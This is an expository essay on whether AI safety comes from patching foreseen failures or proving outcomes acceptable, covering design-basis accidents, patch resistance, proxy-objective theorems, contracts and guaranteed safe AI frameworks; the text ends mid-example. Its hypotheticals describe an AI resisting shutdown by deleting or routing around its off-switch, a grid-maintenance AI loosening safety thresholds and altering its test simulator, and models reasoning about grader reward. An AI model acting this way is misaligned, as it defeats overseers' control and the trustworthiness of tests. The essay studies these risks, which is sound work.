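# Correcting anticipated failures or proving good outcomes in advance: the debate over designing safe AI by foresight

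## Two ways to make a machine safe before it runs

Engineers can try to make a machine safe before it runs in two ways. They can anticipate how it might fail and change the design until each of those failures is harmless, or they can specify acceptable outcomes and try to prove that the machine will produce only those outcomes. AI safety researchers disagree about which approach can work for a very capable system, and some doubt that either can. The dispute matters most for systems that act in many settings, because their designers cannot examine every setting beforehand.

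*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with ordinary engineering. Nuclear engineers imagine specific events inside a reactor, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design the plant so that none of them becomes a catastrophe. A toaster's designer likewise imagines bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, and the toaster contains no representation of it. A cloth put in the slot may catch fire because the designer didn't anticipate it.

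Nuclear regulators have turned this habit into rules. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. The international design standard requires designers to anticipate all foreseeable events that could have serious consequences, according to training slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. That requirement is limited to foreseeable events, and the NRC has a separate term, *beyond design-basis accidents*, for sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened its requirements on natural hazards larger than the site survey had predicted, and on the independence of successive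 layers of protection. Reactor engineers therefore do not rely entirely on a list of anticipated accidents, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's description of them is slightly too simple.

Chess programs broke with this approach. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have worked from a stored list of good replies. Chess has far too many positions to list, and a machine that only repeated its programmers' choices would have played no better than they did. The programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict individual moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that they still had justified confidence that the moves would tend to steer the game into positions that the rules of chess define as won. This criterion is "non-local", meaning that it concerns a move's distant results instead of the move itself.

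Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second in 1997, typically looking six to eight pairs of moves ahead, according to Murray Campbell, the team's AI specialist, in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. It scored positions partly by patterns that the team had built into its chips. For most of a game it couldn't search to the end, so it relied on these scores instead of knowing which moves would win. Grandmasters played against the machine to expose its weaknesses, and the team fixed those it could. Campbell still thought a drawn match was the most likely result. According to Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, an odd move in the first game, which may have shaken Kasparov's confidence, apparently came from a bug. Deep Blue won because its makers had combined search with years of finding and fixing faults, although nobody had proved anything about its results.

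Such a proof exists for checkers. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gave an explicit strategy that never loses, whichever side it plays and whatever the opponent does. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team worked back from the end of the game to compute the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position in that database. The effort began in 1989 and, with one long break, lasted until 2007. Checkers was an easy case in one respect, because its rules define exactly what each move does and what counts as losing.

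Bostrom and Yudkowsky apply the lesson of chess to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across many domains as people can. The millions of different things humans do to feed themselves share a result, but no short description of the behaviour would cover them all. Humans also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had ever dealt with a vacuum. A general AI would likewise act in settings that nobody had met before, so its designers could not specify good behaviour act by act. They would have to specify it as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This can be a property of the design only if the system, unlike a toaster, works out the consequences of what it does.

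Designers who cannot foresee a machine's acts cannot confirm that each one is safe in every setting, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that designers "must verify what the system is trying to do". They admit that this sounds odd, comparing it to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will fly by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. Still, they find it hard to see what other guarantee is possible for a general intelligence, and they suggest that inspecting its cognitive design might confirm that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical.

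This argument concerns what to verify and leaves open whether anyone can do it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that an assurance is only a hope unless the procedure behind it would never pass an unsafe system, but they do not describe such a procedure. Their chess example also makes the task look easier than it is, because the rules of chess settle whether a game is won, while no comparable rule settles whether an outcome is harmful. Good aims would not be enough either, because a system that aims to avoid harm can still miscalculate the effects of its actions.

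### A robot that must not break things

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a household robot that earns a numerical reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, since the reward depends only on the box. Knocking over the vase is a *failure mode*, a specific way a system can produce a harmful result. Subtracting reward for a toppled vase would be a *patch*, a change that blocks one observed or foreseen failure mode and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every such disruption.

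The other approach starts from the *acceptable class*, the set of outcomes that designers count as good enough. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes belong to this class. "The robot breaks nothing" is too strict, because it would forbid making an omelette. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares breaking eggs with breaking a vase. Both are irreversible, but the robot can walk around the vase and cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the specification has to allow the eggs to be broken and forbid breaking the vase. General formulas have trouble with this. As Amodei and colleagues point out, a robot penalised for every difference between the room now and the room at the start will also resist changes that other people make. It might take a book out of its owner's hands and put it back on the shelf.

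A specification about outcomes also requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, such as how hard a bump will tip the vase or how fast a child may run into the room. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a general framework from these three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They would check the effects of the system's outputs, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind inspecting what the system is trying to do. They would accept a system whose inner workings nobody understands so long as its outputs pass.

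### What a proof establishes

Whatever the verifier checks, its result has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the general case as

E, M ⊨ P

where M is the system, E is a description of its environment, P is the property, and the symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies". Engineers write E down to make their assumptions explicit. The proof then covers every case that E allows, including cases that no tester would have time to try. But E and P go into the proof as givens, and somebody has to check them by other means. Verification also reaches only those properties that someone has managed to formalise, and Wing suspects that some desirable ones, such as being ethical, may never be among them.

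As a safeguard, engineers usually make E include more behaviour than the environment can really produce. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined boundary between system and environment. A car in rush-hour traffic has no such boundary, and engineers must also model the people around it.

Physical robots can still come within reach of proof when the property is narrow. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, produced machine-checked proofs that a robot on the ground never collides with anything while it is moving, a property known as passive safety. They assume, among other things, a known upper limit on the speed of obstacles. A simplified calculation, which ignores reaction time, shows what that assumption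 does. A robot moving at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a time of v/b to stop and covers a distance of v²/(2b). In the same time an obstacle no faster than V covers at most Vv/b. The robot is therefore safe if it starts braking while the gap is still larger than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b

If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and V is set at 2 metres per second, the required gap is 1.25 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second would require a gap of 1.75 metres. If the robot starts braking only when the child is 1.3 metres away, the two can collide while the robot is still moving. The theorem remains true because it applies only to speeds up to V.

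The choice of property needs as much care. A passively safe robot may stop where an oncoming person can no longer avoid it, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stricter property, that the robot leaves others room to brake. They acknowledge that the method can establish that the model contains no bugs of the specified kind, but not that the model is realistic.

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky describes a sound proof of the wrong property. A builder proves that a program can answer a password attempt only with "Yep" or "Nope", and concludes that it cannot leak the password. But the proof doesn't cover how long the program takes to reply. The program compares the attempt with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so an attempt with the right first letter takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker who times a million attempts can recover the password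 letter by letter.

Designers can include some of their doubt about the assumptions in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved to meet its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day, so the bound for the day is about 92 per cent if ε is one in a million and just over 99 per cent if it is one in ten million. They respond to the objection that the world model may be wrong by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world and that a world model only makes them explicit. Designers who test a robot in one home and sell it for use in others, for example, are assuming that the homes are alike. The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether the assumptions behind a proof are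 easier to check than those behind a test.

### Three claims that need separate support

The case for proof often conflates the claims that failures cannot all be listed in advance, that proof is possible, and that proof is necessary. The first claim is plausible in open-ended settings, because there are many kinds of "vase", and the revisions after Fukushima show that even a careful list may need correcting after an accident. Even if the claim is true, it gives no reason to think that proof would do better, because designers who cannot list the ways a robot might do harm may be just as unable to define harm.

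Proof is already possible for checkers and for the collision properties of ground robots, where exact rules or a few physical bounds describe enough of the world. For homes, hospitals or conversation, it remains a research aim. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and refine them as they act. It presents this as a vision, with some early results.

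The most demanding claim is that proof is necessary, meaning that no weaker evidence could justify running the system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, because testing has limits, the more dangerous AI systems will need guarantees based on a world model. They observe that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. This is good evidence that testers miss failures, but whether proof is necessary also depends on whether those failures will do harm that nobody can correct afterwards. In checkers, a missed failure loses a game, and the program Chinook was far stronger than any human player by 1996, eleven years before its makers had a proof.

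People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Yudkowsky favours formal methods where they are available, but he doubts that people could ever know they had secured a system against a superintelligence. He wants the first line of defence to be an AI that does not want to do harm. He writes that a security professional asked for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Anyone who thinks proof is both necessary and impossible has a reason not to build the system at all.

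These disagreements have produced four positions. Critics of patching hold that a capable system will tend to find a way around each prohibition, so patches move the problem instead of removing it. Advocates of proof want designers to define acceptable behavior mathematically and prove, before the system runs, that it will stay within that definition. Advocates of testing and release answer that designers learn about most failures from use and can correct them while the harm is still small. Advocates of partial guarantees look for narrower properties, such as people always being able to switch the system off, that designers might secure without a complete list of failures or a full description of good outcomes.

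## Why a list of failures may never be complete

Critics of patching call a problem *patch-resistant* if simple patches only move it elsewhere. Such a problem may still have a solution, but designers shouldn't expect the obvious fixes to work. *Patch resistance*, an article on Arbital, a website of essays about AI alignment, explains the term and traces most such problems to one of two causes. The first is that some harmful acts are useful for almost any goal, and the second is that what people value is too complicated for a short description to capture.

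### Useful subgoals and complicated values

Suppose designers want to be able to switch an AI off, so they write a shutdown function into its code. The AI can modify its own code and will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it deletes the function. The designers respond by subtracting a million points from its score if it deletes or disables the function. The AI now leaves the function alone and writes a second function that reboots it after each shutdown. When the designers subtract a million points for running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate program that pursues the goal while the AI itself is off.

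This AI has a reason to stay active even though nobody gave it survival as a goal, because a running system can usually do more for its goal than a stopped one, whatever the goal is. Theorists call a subgoal like this *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that it helps with so many final goals that very different systems would adopt it. Each patch in the sequence blocks one way for the AI to stay active without removing its reason to do so.

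The other cause appears when designers try to describe something good. They notice that doing good tends to make people happy and that happy people smile, so they build an AI that tries to increase smiling. It proposes to hold people's lips in a smile with metal pins. The designers redefine the goal as the brain states that normally produce smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic modification that makes the brain produce its own opiates. They specify that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. Each description matches what the designers want under ordinary conditions, but the AI can create conditions in which it doesn't.

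The two sequences call for different remedies. In the shutdown case the designers know exactly what they want, but the AI has a reason to prevent it. The designers in the happiness case can't say what they want, so they have a problem even though the AI isn't resisting anyone. Arbital attributes this to the many independent details in human values. Getting one detail right doesn't help with the others, so the best outcome under a simple description will almost certainly be poor by human standards.

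Early AI programmers had a similar problem when they tried to express everyday reasoning in formal logic. Given rules such as "an alarm means a burglar" and "an earthquake sets off the alarm", they had to add an exception for an alarm during an earthquake, and such exceptions multiplied. They stopped multiplying once researchers found causal models, which represent all these inferences compactly, so the precedent also gives some support to the other side. Arbital answers that human values probably lack the simple core that causal reasoning has. That is a conjecture, and it leaves open whether a system could learn a general rule from many patches, which experiments on language models can test.

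### The nearest unblocked strategy

The mechanism behind both sequences can be written down. Let A be the set of options that an AI can think of, and let U(x) be the score it gives to option x. It chooses X, the option with the highest score. The designers dislike X, so they define a forbidden set B that contains it and subtract a penalty c from everything in B:

U′(x) = U(x) − c if x is in B, and U′(x) = U(x) otherwise

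If the penalty c is large enough, the AI now chooses the best option outside the penalised set B. Options that share the features that made X score well tend to score well too, so the new choice X′ is likely to be the unpenalised option most like X, which is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

Suppose an AI's criterion scores giving people heroin at 100, giving them cocaine at 98 and telling them jokes at 10. If the designers put a penalty of 100 on heroin, the AI gives people cocaine instead. If they put the same penalty on both, it tells jokes, and the designers may think they have succeeded. But the AI can conceive of more options as it becomes more capable. If it later thinks of a new drug that scores 97, it will drop the jokes, even though nobody has changed its criterion. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a longer sequence of this kind, in which the AI moves from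 giving people heroin to paying others to do so, and then to planning an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. It thinks of the next harmful option only once it can stop the designers from editing its goal. If this account is right, good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that a more capable version of the same system will behave well.

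Maximisation guarantees only that X′ is the best option left, not that it resembles X. If the designers have blocked everything near X, the best option left may be the jokes. Arbital therefore lists three preconditions. The AI must choose options for their consequences, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of X, and the designers must lack an exact criterion of value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works completely because none of the other eight squares is almost the centre. Chess is too rich for anyone to check every option this way, but its programmers have an exact definition of a win, so they don't need to forbid bad moves one by one.

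Human behaviour gives the argument some support. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a close variant that is technically legal. People are far from perfect maximisers, so this effect evidently doesn't depend on perfect maximisation. But a law that some people evade can still prevent much harm. Evasion defeats a law's purpose only if the evaders can do nearly as much damage as before.

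Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. A list of permitted strategies will also have gaps, but these make the system less useful, while gaps in a list of prohibitions can make it dangerous.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

A *proxy objective* is the goal a system is given as a stand-in for what its designers want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what can happen when a proxy leaves something out. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a human's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only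 J of the L attributes (J < L), and the robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as the limits allow.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's list ends at its lowest value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute on its list, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

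The lowest value might be harmless, and the main theorem gives the condition under which it isn't. For any level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be *compact*, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Optimising the proxy will then eventually push the human's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind described and for every method of optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so no weaker condition would give the same result.

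Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are difficult, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. Designers who judged the system by its early results would think it was working.

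The same paper proposes that the human inspect the world at regular intervals, with the option to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute in an instant for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which destroys no resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one. If the human lists the J attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, every gain in the proxy close to the present state is also a gain in utility. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and the human inspects it every δ units of time, the world moves a distance of at most εδ between inspections. Utility keeps rising as long as that distance stays within the region where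 the proxy is reliable. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated updates to the proxy lead to the best possible state.

The theorem therefore supports revising a list over keeping it fixed. But it assumes that the human knows, at every inspection, how much each attribute matters, including attributes the robot has not been told about. Real designers who forgot an attribute may not be monitoring it. The robot must also let the human change its proxy, which the AI in the shutdown sequence tried to prevent.

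### Costly omissions and fatal ones

How much omitting an attribute from the list reduces value depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose value depends on four attributes, and a robot divides twelve units of resource evenly among those on its list, giving the others nothing. If value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, a list of k attributes yields √(12k). If value is the product of the amounts, omitting any attribute reduces it to zero.

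| Attributes on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 3.46 | 4.90 | 6.00 | 6.93 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Product, if no attribute can fall below one unit | 9 | 25 | 49.3 | 81 |

With the sum of square roots, each addition to the list helps, and three attributes out of four already secure 87 per cent of the best result. The product, however, is zero until the list is complete, so designers who extended it one attribute at a time would see no improvement until the last step and might give up before then. Some omissions, such as opera, would only make the world poorer, while others, such as breathable air, would make it worthless to people whatever else it contained. The dispute over patching therefore depends partly on whether the omitted things are essential.

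The bottom row shows why the theorem needs an omitted attribute that can fall far enough. If something outside the robot's objective keeps every attribute at one unit or more, each attribute added to the objective helps again, even though value is still a product. Whether the robot helps also depends on what people had before. With value measured as the sum of square roots, people who already had an even split, worth 6.93, would lose by using a robot whose objective lists three attributes, while people who had nothing would gain.

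An objective can also include everything that matters and still have a damaging flaw. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal worth M but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at a stepping stone to the goal, the agent will stay there permanently. If it can collect M only once in a thousand steps, the goal averages M/1000 a step, far less than M/20.

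*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews a result on proxies that equal the true goal plus an error. Whether heavy optimisation of such a proxy helps or harms depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good outcomes. As extreme errors become more common, selecting for a high proxy score first becomes useless and then harmful. To know whether an imperfect objective is safe to pursue, designers would have to know how wrong it is in extreme cases, which are the cases they have seen least.

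### How much designers would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a more recent theorem about the length of the list. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could forbid both acts once they had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a patch can typically rule out any particular failure, but they argue there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

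Their theorem puts a lower limit on the information that designers must supply. In simplified notation,

I ≥ D/p

Here I is the number of bits of information about the designers' wishes that the objective must contain. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain overall if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable performance and the performance expected from maximising an arbitrary objective. D arises because designers have to identify a safe outcome. They also need a contingency plan of about 1/p safe alternatives, because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

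This limit depends heavily on D and p. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the limit is 2.3 billion bits, or just under 300 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p is far smaller or if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes an enormous amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, but these are rough guesses.

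The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows that a blackout is bad in one city can infer that it is bad in the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues show that this may not reduce the number of alternatives needed, but only by also assuming that an agent able to reach one outcome in a group could reach them all. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The result therefore shows how a list could be impossible to finish, but not that the list for any real system is. It concerns an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think that updating the objective during use would make the designers'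 task easier, and that limiting how hard the system optimises would too.

### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists knew about incomplete instructions long before AI designers did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function to an employment contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the employee receives for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because people can't foresee every event, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later.

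Incomplete instructions are tolerable as long as something outside them fills the gaps, which is why people can still trade under incomplete contracts. If an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room and says nothing about vases, she will still walk around a vase in her path. Custom and law add an implied term to her contract, and if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. If a dispute arises, a court can decide what the contract should have provided, and the parties can renegotiate when circumstances change. They can also agree in advance who will decide anything the contract leaves open, which is how economists understand property and control rights.

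A machine doesn't get this support automatically, since it has no reputation to lose and feels no shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will have to build systems that can predict which acts a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. They consider writing the community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but still wrong if the patients regard the vase as sacred. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison with contracts to language models, for which nobody could define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Predicted condemnation is also a proxy, so a system that searched hard enough might find harmful acts that it wrongly predicts the community wouldn't condemn.

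Contract theory also shows that a longer list can be worse than a shorter one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Every addition to the list helped in the square-root example, where the unlisted attributes were already getting nothing. When unlisted attributes still receive some effort, rewarding one more measurable thing can take that effort away.

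### Whether the system searches for a maximum

These arguments mostly assume a system that searches hard for the highest score on a fixed criterion. A commenter on Arbital's article about unblocked strategies doubted that anyone would build one, because maximising an explicit goal minus a set of improvised penalties looked so hopeless that sensible designers would try something else. The article's author replied that the alternatives would probably also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out their details.

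Designers train language models, often with rewards, rather than programming a goal into them. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the common belief that a trained system will aim at its reward. On this view, a reward changes the system during training but need not become what the system pursues afterwards. A penalty in training then alters the system's habits, perhaps more broadly or more narrowly than the designers intended, rather than giving it a new criterion U′ to search for loopholes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites the example of an agent that received rewards for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Adjusting the reward for the coin might have done little to change the agent's behavior, because it was not pursuing coins.

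The same paper gives a reason to take the original premise seriously. Versions of several leading models, examined during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) would reward, without any special prompting. A model that aimed at the grader's approval would come close to the system in Arbital's argument, because it would be free to take any harmful action that the grader failed to penalise. Such reasoning doesn't establish that a model has this aim, however, since it might think about the grader only to work out what the task requires.

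Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistently models fail by giving them the same tasks many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the error into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards the same wrong result, and *variance*, inconsistency from one attempt to the next. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. This matters for patching because a filter that covers half of all random failures should prevent about half of them, whereas a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal can switch to actions the filter misses.

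The experiment is limited evidence against the argument about lists, because its tasks had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' judgement, no serious flaw in their objectives. It could show models behaving inconsistently but not exploiting a faulty goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is faulty, the errors it causes would come to dominate as models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged, so better error correction could make a system more consistent without improving its goal.

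Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that difficult work will produce the kind of search the critics fear. An AI that could cure cancer would meet obstacles nobody had foreseen, so it couldn't rely on memorised steps and would have to work out which actions led to the result. It can also treat a prohibition as an obstacle to work around. An AI forbidden to make false statements, for instance, could mislead people by choosing which true facts to reveal. Barnett and Gillen assume only that the AI is persistent enough to finish hard projects, not that it maximises perfectly, and they did not think the systems of 2024 were dangerously goal-directed.

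Their argument gives reason to expect a strong search in systems that do original research, but it doesn't show how such a system will treat a prohibition. A determined scientist works around a broken instrument but still refuses to experiment on people without their consent, because she doesn't see consent as an obstacle. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI could have such constraints, but they doubt that training on behaviour can instil the intended ones. An AI that avoids cheating in training may have learned that cheating is wrong, or it may only have come to believe, falsely, that cheating doesn't work. Its behaviour would be the same in either case until it discovered that the belief was false.

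## The case for proving outcomes acceptable in advance

If designers cannot tell from an AI's behaviour in training whether it rejects cheating or merely expects cheating to fail, they need a safeguard that works in both cases. Advocates of proof would examine how the system's outputs affect the world and let it act only where they can put an upper limit on the chance of an unacceptable result. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, call this approach *guaranteed safe AI*.

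Part of the case comes from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers later developed a deeper theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade. Some of that theory presumably came from studying collapses, so the history also gives some support to people who would rather learn from failures.

The argument about the limits of testing is stronger. If a driverless car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that figure no longer holds if other drivers get used to driverless cars and start to behave more aggressively around them. Sabotage is even harder to test for, because someone can plant a flaw that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it.

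### What each part takes in and gives out

The framework has a precise definition. Let S be the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions open to the system, and O the set of things it can observe. A policy π is a rule that chooses what the system does next, given everything it has observed and done so far. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The three parts are then functions:

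world model m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

safety specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

verifier V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

Here Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers often can't assign reliable probabilities to events, especially to what people will do. A pedestrian might stop, run or turn back, and the model can include all three without assigning a probability to each. The verifier must then show that the car is safe whichever the pedestrian does.

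The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier returns a range for that number, such as 0.9999 to 1. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the range lies within limits that people have set, ideally by collective deliberation. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

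*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a sample specification that requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Accidents that would have happened anyway therefore don't count against the AI, but an AI that does nothing while someone drowns also meets the specification.

A system can completely satisfy a specification in this framework, unlike the objectives that critics of patching worry about. Dalrymple and colleagues require an upper limit so that the system has no reason to do more once it has done enough. This limit weakens the optimization pressure behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but a policy can still meet a specification while ruining something the specification leaves out.

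The framework keeps the world model separate from the AI because the world may be easier to describe than the AI's skill. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the policy may be easier to understand in some domains, where designers could prove things about it directly. They also point out that a specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its components. For example, nobody knows how to formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but engineers can define a collision.

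### How much counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. A few rungs show the range:

| Part | Near the bottom | Partway up | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
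| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, as an opaque AI interprets them | 4: formal logic, with neural networks linking some of its terms to physical states | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

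"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A verifier at level 6 will find any failure eventually, but after a week of searching nobody can tell how much it has missed. At level 8, a formula gives the share of possibilities still uncovered when the designers stop the search. At level 9, the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure. The paper's formal definition is looser, because it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited data or computing time. A system could therefore meet the definition without having the kind of guarantee that would justify switching it on today.

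The line is less sharp for the other two parts, where some approaches qualify only if their details turn out well. Designers can also mix levels within one system, using an almost fully rigorous model of a sensor and a much rougher one of the people around it. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. The collision proofs for ground robots, for example, would sit at about level 9 for the verifier but only at level 3 for the specification, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

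The guarantee also doesn't have to be permanent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe state unless it passes verification again. While it runs, a monitor would compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if they differ. The backup is needed in cases such as a moving car, where the controller can't just be switched off. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts a safe trip only because it has no data on the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

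### A proof that needs no list of failures

A small example shows how a proof can cover failures that nobody has listed. Suppose a system starts at position k = 0 and there is a hazard at k = 10. At each moment the system drifts one step towards the hazard with probability 0.25 and one step away with probability 0.75, with no limit to how far away it can drift.

Designers who tried to list the ways this system can fail would never finish. It can reach the hazard in ten steps in one way, in twelve steps in ten ways, in fourteen steps in 65 ways, and so on without end. The proof instead uses a single function of the system's position:

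B(k) = 3ᵏ⁻¹⁰

This function equals 1 at the hazard, is always positive, and shrinks by a factor of three with each step away. From any position k, its expected value one step later is

0.25 × 3ᵏ⁻⁹ + 0.75 × 3ᵏ⁻¹¹ = (0.75 + 0.25) × 3ᵏ⁻¹⁰ = B(k)

So the expected value of B stays at its starting value, B(0) = 3⁻¹⁰, after any number of steps, even if the system stops moving once it hits the hazard.

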